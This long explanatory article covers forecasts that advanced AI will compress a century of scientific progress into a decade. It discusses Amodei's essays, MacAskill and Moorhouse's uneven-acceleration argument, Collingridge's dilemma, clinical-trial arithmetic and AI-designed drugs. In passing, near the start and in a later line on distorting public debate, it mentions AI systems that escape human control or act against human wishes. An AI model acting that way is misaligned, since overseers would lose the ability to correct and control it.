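# Compressed scientific progress from advanced AI and its unforeseen social risks

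## What compressed progress means and why its side effects are hard to foresee

Compressed progress is scientific, technological or economic change that happens within years but would have taken decades at the earlier pace. Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies expect advanced AI to cause it, because AI could do research on a scale that no human workforce can match. Most writing on the dangers of such AI deals with systems that escape human control, people who use them as weapons, or governments that use them to tighten their hold on power. A separate worry is that even if these dangers are avoided, the AI does what people want, and the new medicines and machines are welcome, such rapid change could still harm society in ways that nobody predicted.

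Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, devotes a section of *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026, to this case. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei sorts the risks of AI into five groups. Four are familiar: AI systems that act against human wishes, people who use AI to destroy, rulers or companies that use it to seize power, and economic disruption. The fifth is indirect effects, and to discuss it he assumes that people have dealt with the other four. He thinks a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade" would then be hugely positive but would still bring problems caused by the speed of change itself. He had made a similar forecast for medicine in 2024.

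He gives three examples and says that no list could be complete. First, rapid advances in biology might, within a few years, give people much longer lives or the means to raise human intelligence, but trying to make people smarter might also make them less stable or more power-seeking. Second, ordinary commerce might lead to unhealthy relationships with AI, even if no one intends harm. He mentions delusions that chatbots seem to feed, romances with AI, and a future in which an AI watches a person all day and tells them what to do and say, so that they live well but have no freedom. The third example concerns purpose. People who base their self-worth on the economic value they produce would have to find another basis for it, and society might handle that change badly.

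Amodei hopes that AI itself will help people anticipate and prevent such problems, provided that they have systems they can trust and that work on their behalf. He adds that nothing guarantees this.

Amodei builds his essay around "powerful AI", his term for AI that exceeds Nobel-level experts in most fields, works alone for long periods and runs in millions of copies. He compares it to a country of geniuses. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that such a country would immediately start improving AI further. He therefore thinks it is mostly the wrong question to ask what several years alongside these geniuses would be like, since they would not stay at that level for that long. The objection has some force because Amodei himself says that AI has begun to speed up AI development. Even if the geniuses improve quickly, though, the problems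 on Amodei's list still arise, only sooner and alongside stranger ones.

### Three different accelerations

Discussions of a century of progress in a decade tend to conflate three claims, each of which can be true even if the next is false: that AI research will speed up, that science in general will speed up, and that daily life will change as fast as the science does.

AI research is easier to accelerate than most science because much of it consists of writing and running code. If AI systems do that work, better AI can produce better AI, and a sharp acceleration of this kind is called an intelligence explosion. A technology explosion is a faster pace across science in general, and it requires more than faster AI research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue from the growth of AI research labour that a technology explosion is likely, but they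 expect it to be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would gain most, because researchers in those fields can make a lot of progress through reasoning and simulation. High-energy physics and drug development would gain less, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

How fast AI changes daily life also depends on adoption. Amodei suspects that powerful AI will arrive in much less than five years, but he gives one to five years for the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs because many firms adopt new tools slowly. Others expect a much longer delay. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind take fast progress seriously, but they also leave room for the view that human-level AI will turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and a pace that societies can adjust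 to.

Amodei's examples do not all depend on faster science. Radical changes to human biology require science, including clinical work, to speed up, but unhealthy attachment to chatbots requires only that many people use them.

In January 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI was producing much of the code at his company and already substantially speeding up its work on the next generation of models. He thought the company might be one or two years from a point where one generation of AI builds the next without human help. His account covers only his own firm, but Genewein and colleagues give figures for the field. They estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms need about a third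 as much computation for the same result, which together give a factor of 11.25. They also list recent feats by AI, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and drafting repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Even so, they write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun". Effective compute is an input to AI progress, and two of its three components, better chips and more money, were growing before AI could contribute to research. If each further gain in ability needs many times more computation than the last, as they say it may, tenfold growth in effective compute would produce only steady progress.

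### Second-order risks and unknown unknowns

A second-order risk is a harm that follows indirectly from a technology's success or spread, rather than from its failure or deliberate misuse. A fatal crash caused by faulty brakes is a failure of the car, and using a car to escape a bank robbery is misuse. But cars also led to retail parks on the edge of town, as the science writer Philip Ball points out, and they did so by working as intended. Because customers could drive, shops could leave the town centre, and people without cars then had to travel further for groceries. Indirect effects can also be good. For example, Ball credits the bicycle with advancing women's rights.

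An unknown unknown is a possible harm that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can estimate its probability or prepare for it specifically. Motorists in 1900 knew that cars could collide, but nobody foresaw that cars would lead to retail parks. Someone who had thought hard about shops, land prices and petrol might have predicted them.

Indirect harms and unforeseen harms overlap but are not the same, since a harm can be indirect and still familiar. Amodei introduces his section as a catchall for unknown unknowns, then names three things that people had been discussing for years. Mowshowitz calls one of them, the loss of purpose, so obvious that it counts as a "Known Known". This hardly refutes Amodei, who offers the three only as illustrations, but it does show a difficulty for anyone writing on the subject. A writer can give examples of indirect harms but not of unknown unknowns, because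 any harm he can name is already known.

### Why people fail to see side effects coming

Social scientists have worked on this problem for about a century. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton distinguished five causes in his paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. People act in ignorance, often because finding out more would take longer than the situation allows. They make errors, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so badly that they do not consider other consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel that their basic values require an action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example was Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate in fewer and fewer hands, which encouraged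 workers to organise and so helped to slow that concentration.

Merton's list suggests limits to how much AI can help us foresee side effects. Better analysis should reduce ignorance and catch errors, but it does much less about interest. A company that badly wants to launch a product this quarter has the same motive to ignore a warning from a machine as from its own staff, and that motive may be stronger if its rivals are also moving faster. Public predictions also change what people do, so a warning that people heed will look afterwards like a false alarm, which makes even success hard to recognise.

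Even foreseen harms can also persist if laws and institutions adapt slowly. William F. Ogburn, another American sociologist, introduced the term "cultural lag" in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He separated material culture, such as machines and buildings, from the laws, customs and institutions that people adapt to it, and he argued that material culture usually changes first. His best-known example is industrial accidents. American factories had plenty of dangerous machinery by about 1870, but most states passed laws to compensate injured workers only in the 1910s. In between, a worker who lost a hand had to sue under legal rules that judges had developed for small workshops. People knew that machines were maiming workers, but the harm lasted some forty years because the remedy was slow.

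If machinery had changed ten times faster while legislatures kept their usual speed, a forty-year wait for laws would have spanned as much change in machinery as four centuries did at the old pace. The laws would have addressed equipment that factories had long since scrapped.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, combined the problems of knowledge and delay in what became known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can still control a technology but do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Late control is difficult partly for political reasons. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the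 UCLA Law Review, people and institutions adjust their behavior around a technology as it spreads, and those with an interest in keeping it then resist changes. In the retail park example, shoppers have already bought second cars by the time the council regrets the development.

Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work, which was largely about ways around it that did not depend on better forecasting. He wanted societies to choose technologies that they could correct later at tolerable cost, to keep several options open so that they did not depend on one, and to watch continually for errors. He preferred many small units to a few very large ones, since a small unit is cheaper to abandon. He also thought that planners could avoid big mistakes by learning from earlier decisions of the same kind, even where they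 knew little about the particular technology.

But all of this takes time. Keeping options open helps little unless people have time to compare them before one becomes dominant, and monitoring helps only if its results arrive while change is still easy.

### Uneven acceleration

Speed alone would not make any of this worse. If every process in history ran ten times faster, including thought, argument, elections and the healing of wounds, the same events would occur in the same order and nobody would notice. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, start from this point. They worry that technology would speed up while people and their institutions mostly would not. Their term for this is asymmetric acceleration, and a plainer one is uneven acceleration: some activities speed up greatly while others, often checking, learning and lawmaking,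 keep their old pace.

They also describe the reverse case, in which the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives on its actual dates but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have about a tenth of the waking time to understand the same inventions, which is roughly what a tenfold speed-up of technology would mean if human thinking did not speed up with it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. The discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb then fall about 200 days apart, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would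 probably have chosen a quite different and far riskier course. His remark is the closest thing to evidence in this thought experiment. The other examples rescale historical dates to show what a uniform tenfold acceleration would look like, but they cannot show that one will occur.

Their more recent example is of an institution that kept its own pace. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the large trial reported its results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A month is a long time in a pandemic, but the agency still authorised the vaccine less than a year after scientists first published the genome of the virus. Institutions that normally take years can hurry when everyone agrees there is an emergency, but side effects that nobody has yet identified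 do not produce that agreement.

A hypothetical example shows how uneven acceleration tightens Collingridge's dilemma. A product takes twenty years to reach nearly everyone and damages health after eight years of use. At that pace, the first patients appear in year eight, when many people have yet to buy it. If the product instead spreads in two years, the damage still takes eight to appear, so the first patients appear six years after nearly everyone has started using it. AI might help doctors recognise the pattern from fewer cases, but faster analysis would not make the damage itself appear sooner. Laboratory tests or simulation might catch some such harms before the product goes on sale. The example assumes that adoption speeds up, which is the most doubtful of the three accelerations. Where adoption stays slow, there is as much time as before to correct problems before the product reaches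 nearly everyone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with rapid progress, so some preparation has to happen beforehand. They do not claim that rapid progress would be worse than slow progress. They describe the last century as chaotic and tragic, but note that the world was richer, freer and better informed by its end.

### Preparing for what nobody has imagined

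*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* devotes a long section to challenges ranging from new weapons to the legal standing of digital minds. In a short final entry, "Unknown unknowns", MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their list is incomplete and that the technologies nobody has imagined "might be most of them". They add that new concepts are even harder to predict than new devices. They name several areas where human understanding is unfinished, including consciousness, ethics, quantum gravity and the theory of rational decision, and note that a breakthrough in one of these could change how people think about every other challenge on the list. For instance, an advance in the understanding of consciousness might settle whether some AI systems can suffer, and so change what people think they owe those systems.

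Their evidence is again the year 1925. They say the world could have prepared in some ways for the century ahead, but even someone trying hard could not have come close to foreseeing many of its major challenges and new ideas. They do not test this historical judgement in that passage, and there are partial exceptions, since writers had imagined atomic bombs before 1925. But the bomb was easier to imagine than the institutions and habits that grew up around it. Those writers had no idea of deterrence as governments later practised it, or of a test-ban treaty.

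If we can't predict the particular surprises, we could wait and ask better AI when they come, which is close to what Amodei hopes for. MacAskill and Moorhouse think waiting makes sense for some problems but not others. For example, they see little point in spending heavily on a search for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon make the search trivial. But waiting fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could manage it. A system good enough to distort public debate may exist well before one good enough to help govern such systems. Waiting can also miss opportunities that close early, because the first rules in a new area tend to stick. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. New institutions take years to negotiate even with very good advisers, and officials who have not already learned the background may be unable to absorb good advice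 when they get it.

These points weaken Amodei's hope but don't defeat it. They matter most for harms that come early or that need slow human agreement to repair, and least for harms that come late and have a technical fix. Nobody can say in advance which kind an unforeseen harm will be, which favours general precautions like Collingridge's over a plan that relies on one future source of help.

### Von Neumann in 1955

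This worry is older than modern AI. In June 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, published an essay in *Fortune* called *Can We Survive Technology?* He argued that technologies are always beneficial, directly or indirectly, but that their consequences tend to increase instability. He expected a crisis even without accidents or human error. In a passage included in the post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he attributed it to the speed of progress, its probable further acceleration, and the growth of human activity to the scale of the earth itself.

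Von Neumann argued that human reactions and habits fix most time scales, so the faster machines of the industrial revolution mainly increased the scale of what people did rather than the speed. An army or a company could carry out a bigger operation over a wider territory in the same time. The world had room for this growth for a century and a half, but by 1955 that room was running out. The forecast of compressed progress drops his premise about human reactions in the case of research. If AI systems do the thinking, human reaction times no longer set the pace of research, and activities that used to get bigger could start to get faster. Human reaction times still limit how quickly voters, judges and patients can respond.

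In the closing lines, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints, von Neumann wrote that experience shows technological change transforms political and social relationships in ways that no one can work out in advance, and that most "first guesses" about them are wrong. He therefore advised readers not to take either present difficulties or proposed reforms too seriously. He offered no general solution, only a sequence of small, correct decisions from day to day or year to year, which he thought would require patience, flexibility and intelligence.

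## The forecast for medicine: a century of progress in ten years

Von Neumann gave no figure for how fast progress might become. The best-known estimate for a single field is in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, fifteen months before *The Adolescence of Technology*. He predicts that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, and he calls the result the "compressed 21st century". He describes the essay as educated guesses about a world in which everything goes right, and he warns that any of it could easily be wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a comparable figure for technology in general from a model of research growth, but Amodei's argument starts from how biologists make discoveries.

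### Where more intelligence helps

Amodei rejects the view that powerful AI would solve everything within days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. He finds it just as implausible that missing data and social habits already hold science back so much that extra intelligence would add very little.

His own approach borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, the benefit from adding one more unit of something. An air force that has run out of planes gains almost nothing from another pilot, because planes are now the limit. He asks what else runs short once there is a great deal of intelligence.

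He lists five limiting factors. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and delays add up because each experiment often builds on the last. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little. The fourth is human constraints, including laws, habits and fears, which he blames for holding back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth is physical law, which caps the number of transistors on a chip and sets a minimum energy for every bit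 a computer erases.

He regards only one of the five, physical laws, as absolute. Over a longer period, intelligence can find ways around the others, for instance by developing a cell test to replace a slow animal test, or by improving clinical trials. He therefore expects these limits to slow AI most in its early years and less as time goes on. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, which he thinks will probably happen. He expects slow experiments to limit how much it speeds up the other sciences.

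### From one major discovery a year to ten

Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for their field, because better analysis cannot fix bad data. Amodei replies that they are picturing a tool for data analysis, whereas he means a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, tells people or robots how to run them, and invents new ways to measure things.

His central claim is that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. He qualifies this estimate with "perhaps" and "arguably" and gives no count to support it. Most of the discoveries he means are tools. CRISPR lets scientists edit genes in living organisms, optogenetics lets them make a neuron fire by shining light on it, and CAR-T therapy reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks such discoveries could be made at least ten times as often if there were many more talented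 researchers, and he gives three reasons.

The first is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people several times, which suggests skill rather than luck. It could also reflect resources, since a scientist with one famous result can more easily get funding and good students for the next.

His second reason is that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a general gene editor. This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because in the 1980s nobody could tell which of the many odd features of bacteria would be useful. Still, an AI that could read the whole literature without tiring might well have tried more of them.

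Lastly, he argues that ingenuity must matter more than large budgets, because successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts. This partly answers the worry about money. But people remember the cheap projects that worked and forget the ones that failed, and without counting the failures, nobody can tell how much a clever idea improves a project's chance of success.

He adds that most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them in parallel. His proof of principle is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which did far better than decades of careful physical modelling. Ten times the old rate for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years of progress. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in that period, but doubts that a century could fit into one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would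 have to work the first time.

The last step is weaker than the multiplication makes it appear. If major discoveries account for half of progress and the other half keeps its old pace, a tenfold rise in discoveries makes overall progress only 5.5 times faster. That would give 55 years of progress in ten years, at the bottom of his range, and about 27 years in five. The full tenfold speedup depends on his further claim that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries.

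He expects the compressed century to bring prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most genetic disease and most mental illness, and cuts of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths. For cancer, he argues from death rates, which have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, the death rate after a century would still be about 13 percent of today's, and a 95 percent cut would take nearly 150 years. The trend supports his statement that science is on course to eliminate most cancer, but a compressed century would bring a 95 percent cut only if it held more progress than a hundred years of the current trend.

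### Faster laboratories and slow trials

A drug must be discovered and then tested in clinical trials, and AI may not speed up both steps equally. Suppose discovery takes five years and trials take eight, for a total of thirteen. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but doesn't shorten the trials, discovery takes six months and the drug is ready after 8.5 years, an overall speed-up of about 1.5 times. Even instant discovery would raise the speed-up to only about 1.6 times.

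This calculation measures latency, the time one project takes from start to finish. Throughput, the number of projects finished each year, can rise much more. A laboratory that used to need five years for each drug can now begin a new one every six months. If the world's laboratories used to send ten drugs a year into trials, they now send a hundred. Patients notice nothing at first, because the drugs finishing trials over the next eight years left the laboratory before the speed-up. After 8.5 years, a hundred drugs a year finish trials instead of ten, if hospitals can run all the trials.

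The table compares this case with one in which trials take only a year. It assumes for simplicity that every drug passes.

| | Old pace | Discovery ten times faster, 8-year trials | Discovery ten times faster, 1-year trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one drug | 13 years | 8.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Drugs finished in the first ten years | 100 | 235 | 865 |
| Drugs finished each year after that | 10 | 100 | 100 |
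| Drugs in trials at any one time | 80 | 800 | 100 |

With eight-year trials, the first decade brings about as many drugs as 23 years at the old pace. With one-year trials, it brings as many as 86 years would, which is within Amodei's range. For patients, the forecast depends at least as much on the length of trials as on the pace of discovery. Trial capacity matters in both cases. With eight-year trials, the number of drugs being tested at once rises to 800, and even with one-year trials, hospitals must recruit ten times as many patients each year unless each trial becomes smaller.

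Amodei assumes about one year per drug. He thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge study to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients they need falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators also move faster when a drug plainly works, though he thinks they should have approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in about two months instead of nine.

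Some drugs do work that well. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's November 2024 reply to Amodei, reports that the HIV drug lenacapavir gave complete protection in a trial of 5,300 women in South Africa and Uganda. But a strong effect does not remove every delay. The COVID vaccine trials gave quick answers partly because the virus was spreading fast, so unvaccinated volunteers soon fell ill. A trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease in healthy people of fifty cannot show that the drug works until enough time has passed for some untreated participants to develop the disease. Amodei acknowledges this problem for drugs against ageing and hopes that AI will produce cell models, animal models or simulations that predict what happens in humans.

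Smaller and shorter trials also reveal fewer side effects. Suppose a drug kills one in every 10,000 people who take it. The chance of seeing even one such death in trials is about 26 percent if 3,000 people take the drug, and 3 percent if 300 do. A small trial can show that a very effective drug works, but doctors would then discover most of its rare harms after approval, when they had ten times as many new drugs to watch.

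### AI-designed drugs in 2025 and 2026

Drugs that AI has helped design give some evidence about which stages of development get faster. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) says that the company's software picked the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. An early trial in China tested the drug on 71 patients for 12 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that patients on a daily dose of 60 mg could on average breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while patients on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. The result is promising, but the trial was short and small.

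In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had taken the drug in a Phase III trial, the large confirmatory stage before approval. The trial aims to recruit 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat each for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III, if all goes well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted the drug special status as a treatment for a rare disease in February 2023, so even on this schedule approval would come more than six years after that decision. AI may have shortened the search for this drug, but most of the remaining time will be spent waiting for patients to join the trial, take the drug and show results.

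Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. AI helped design it, and the drug company Takeda bought it for $4 billion, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. It was tested in two Phase III trials, one with 693 patients over 52 weeks and the other with 1,108 patients over 60 weeks, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026). After 16 weeks, 33.4 percent of patients on the drug in one trial and 25.2 percent in the other had completely clear skin, against about 1 percent on a placebo. In September 2026 Takeda said that the FDA had accepted its application for priority review, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027. Regulatory review therefore takes months in this case, and shortening it further would save little time compared with the length of the trials.

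Zasocitinib targets TYK2, the same protein as an existing drug, Sotyktu. It beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison, but other new pills have also done well. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports rates of clear skin of up to 32 percent at 16 weeks for a pill from Johnson & Johnson and over 40 percent at 24 weeks for one from Alumis, and cautions that comparisons between separate trials can mislead. AI has evidently helped to produce a good drug in a crowded field, but such a drug is quite different from the new tools that Amodei credits with half of biology's progress.

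Other AI-designed drugs have failed. The software company Schrödinger stopped work on one, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials? (2024)*, a paper in *Drug Discovery Today*, is a better guide than any single drug. It examined drugs from companies founded around AI and found that 80 to 90 percent passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety. The usual rate is about half. But as ProMarket, an economics publication, points out, the AI drugs did no better than others in Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works in patients, where about 40 percent passed.

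If those rates held, about 34 of every 100 AI-designed drugs that entered trials would reach Phase III, compared with 20 of every 100 other drugs. That is a useful gain, though it comes from only about two dozen molecules. The result also fits the limits Amodei lists. AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but whether blocking a given protein will cure a disease depends on the complexity of the whole body. None of this refutes his forecast, because the AI that designed these drugs was much weaker than the AI he has in mind.

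AI companies report larger gains in the laboratory. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, collects several such claims from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In one, OpenAI says that thousands of AI agents studied how switching off different genes affects cells across the mouse brain. Its researchers estimate that comparable work would have taken people months to a year. The agents reproduced some known findings and suggested new leads about brain disease, which still need experimental testing. The newsletter calls these results minor and preliminary but is very optimistic, because a human scientist takes decades to train, whereas more computer chips can supply more AI researchers at once. This is a good reason to expect plentiful ideas, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly people can test them.

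### Objections from the laboratory

McCarty, a founding editor of the biology publisher Asimov Press, questions the drug example's assumption that AI would make discovery ten times faster. He draws on the work and writing of laboratory biologists to argue that, even leaving clinical trials aside, laboratory work is slow. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, can take a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA to order fell from about $20 per letter of genetic code in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020.

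He also thinks biologists understand too little for AI to reason its way past these delays. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene put into the bacterium *E. coli* will produce a working protein. When scientists deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died as newborns, while the rest survived and seemed entirely normal. Other proteins can sometimes do a missing protein's job, so knowing an animal's genes is not enough to predict the effect of deleting one. Most measurement methods also show a cell at only one moment and miss how it changes.

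Automation would help, but experiments go wrong in ways that are hard to handle automatically. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the biologist who heads the research organisation FutureHouse. His laboratory took six months to discover that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. A robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily film. Rodriques concluded that people would probably stay closely involved until robots could do that.

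Amodei had already conceded most of this, but he argued that intelligence can also produce better tools, and McCarty's own examples support him. A bacterium from a salt marsh doubles every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as *E. coli*, and could replace it in some experiments. The non-profit E11 Bio hopes to map every connection in a mouse's brain for under $100 million, down from an earlier estimate of $10 billion. McCarty expects AI to help researchers remove such bottlenecks sooner, but he thinks experiments must become faster and data better before AI can do its best work in biology. If those improvements took three years at the old pace and a tenfold speed-up followed, the first ten years would bring 73 years of progress but the first five only 23, so his objection weakens the forecast much more at five years than at ten.

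Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* objects that current AI predicts well within existing theories but is badly suited to replacing them. Its example is William Farr, a Victorian physician who mapped cholera deaths in London and found more of them on low ground. He blamed bad air, but the cause was dirty water from the Thames. An AI trained on his records would have found finer patterns in the same misleading categories. This objection matters less for Amodei's forecast because most of the major discoveries he lists are tools, not new theories. His virtual biologist could also request water samples instead of being confined to Farr's records. But it is still unclear whether it would recognize the need for them, and Amodei's list does include the germ theory of disease.

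### What much longer lives would change

In a footnote, Amodei writes that the pace he describes is probably "close to the limits of what society can absorb" without extreme turbulence. He does not explain how he knows those limits. The most far-reaching item on his list is a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century.

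But life expectancy is an average, and it can nearly double without anyone living to a greater age. If half of all people die at 5 and half at 75, life expectancy is 40. If those who died at 5 lived to 75 instead, it would be 75. He acknowledges that the twentieth-century rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, whereas a lifespan of 150 requires slower ageing. He cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and turtles that live for 200 years. These give some reason to think slower ageing is possible, but doubling the human lifespan remains conjecture. Smaller gains would have similar but smaller social effects.

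The effect on pensions is the easiest to calculate. A person who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 80 has three working years for each year of retirement. If she still retires at 65 but lives to 150, she has 45 working years to pay for 85 years of retirement. To restore the old ratio, she would have to work until about 117. Amodei expects the finances of America's public pension and health programmes to improve greatly, because the ratio of working-age to retired people would change and productivity would grow faster. This could happen if healthier people worked for longer or AI made society rich enough to support them. But better health does not by itself raise the legal retirement age, and voters who are about to retire have good reason to oppose raising it, so any forecast of the political outcome is a guess.

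Governments might also have to decide before they knew how long people would live. Amodei notes that scientists could double the human lifespan within the decade without being able to tell, since nobody would yet have lived long enough to prove it. He therefore wants reliable biological markers of ageing, which would let researchers test a drug without waiting for its users to grow old. Insilico Medicine has made an early attempt at such a test, and says that the drug rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's age from biological measurements. A lower reading does not show that patients will live longer, nor does it rule out harms that take decades to appear.

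Longer lives could also slow the turnover of leaders. A judge appointed for life at 50 would serve for 30 years if she died at 80, but for a century if she died at 150. Dictators and the owners of family companies could keep their positions for much longer too. Science might also suffer. Amodei complains that a lack of support from other scientists often delays promising work for years, and established scientists would have longer to withhold that support. All this is conjecture. Term limits could prevent some of it, and people might tire of their jobs long before a century had passed.

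There is better evidence that access would be unequal, at least at first. McCarty gives the example of a rice variety that survives up to two weeks of flooding. When the badly needed seeds first reached farmers in South Asia, many could not get them because other farmers refused to trade with people of certain castes or communities. Amodei offers the more hopeful example of mobile phones, which began as a product for the rich and quickly became cheap. A simple pill could become cheap in the same way, but a treatment prepared from each patient's own cells would probably stay expensive for longer. In the meantime, people who could afford to live decades longer would also have that much longer to accumulate wealth.

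### Altered bodies and minds

Amodei uses the term "biological freedom" for people's full control over their weight, appearance, reproduction and other bodily processes. He expects similar control over the mind, with better drugs for mood and attention and perhaps improvements in mental ability. Milder versions already exist in birth control, weight-loss drugs, caffeine and Ritalin, so people would probably use stronger ones. The idea that they would feel forced to is more speculative, but if most of a firm's staff took a drug that let them concentrate for twelve hours, a colleague who refused it might find that her job now required the same.

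The biological risk has firmer support. Many proteins do several jobs in the body, so a change that improves one trait can affect another. Amodei notes that parents who screen embryos for mental illness might unknowingly select against good traits that occur with the disease. He adds that recent genetic studies suggest such links may be weaker than scientists had thought. He later worries that people made more intelligent might also become less stable, which is a stronger version of the same idea, but he gives no evidence for that combination.

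Adults can usually stop taking a drug that changes them for the worse, even if the damage remains, but a child cannot undo a choice her parents made when she was an embryo. Children would also take as long to grow up as they do now, however fast research moved, so most parents could adopt a new form of embryo selection long before anyone saw its effect on adult character.

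## The growth model behind a century of technology in a decade

Amodei's forecast for medicine rests on a guess about how often biologists make major discoveries. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated how much faster technology as a whole would improve if AI systems joined the research workforce. They started from an equation that economists already used to explain long-run growth. It relates the pace of progress to the amount of research people do.

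The equation has two main quantities. A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure as total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from each combined unit of labour and capital. S is research effort, counted in researchers. The model is

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. The constant α only sets the scale.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. When the number of researchers doubles, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, because some of the new researchers repeat work that others are already doing. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Once technology is twice as good, the same researchers improve it only about a fifth as fast, since they have already made the easier discoveries.

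Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who found that the effective number of researchers had risen about twentyfold since 1930 while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. They estimated β from that history, but λ is closer to an assumption. If researchers never duplicated one another's work, the same history would give a β of 3.1.

Steady progress requires the two effects to cancel. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, about the average since 1930. Then S^0.75 grows by 3 percent a year. The growth rate of technology stays constant only if A^2.4 also grows by 3 percent a year, so A grows by 3 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year. At that rate, technology becomes about 3.5 times as good in a century.

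### How much research a century of progress takes

To fit the same improvement into ten years, technology must grow by about 12.5 percent a year. At the start, that requires S^0.75 to be ten times as large, so S must be about 21.5 times as large (10^(1/0.75)). Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly, so research effort must also keep growing by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse compound that growth over ten years to get a factor of 29, then multiply by 21.5 to get a total factor of about 620.

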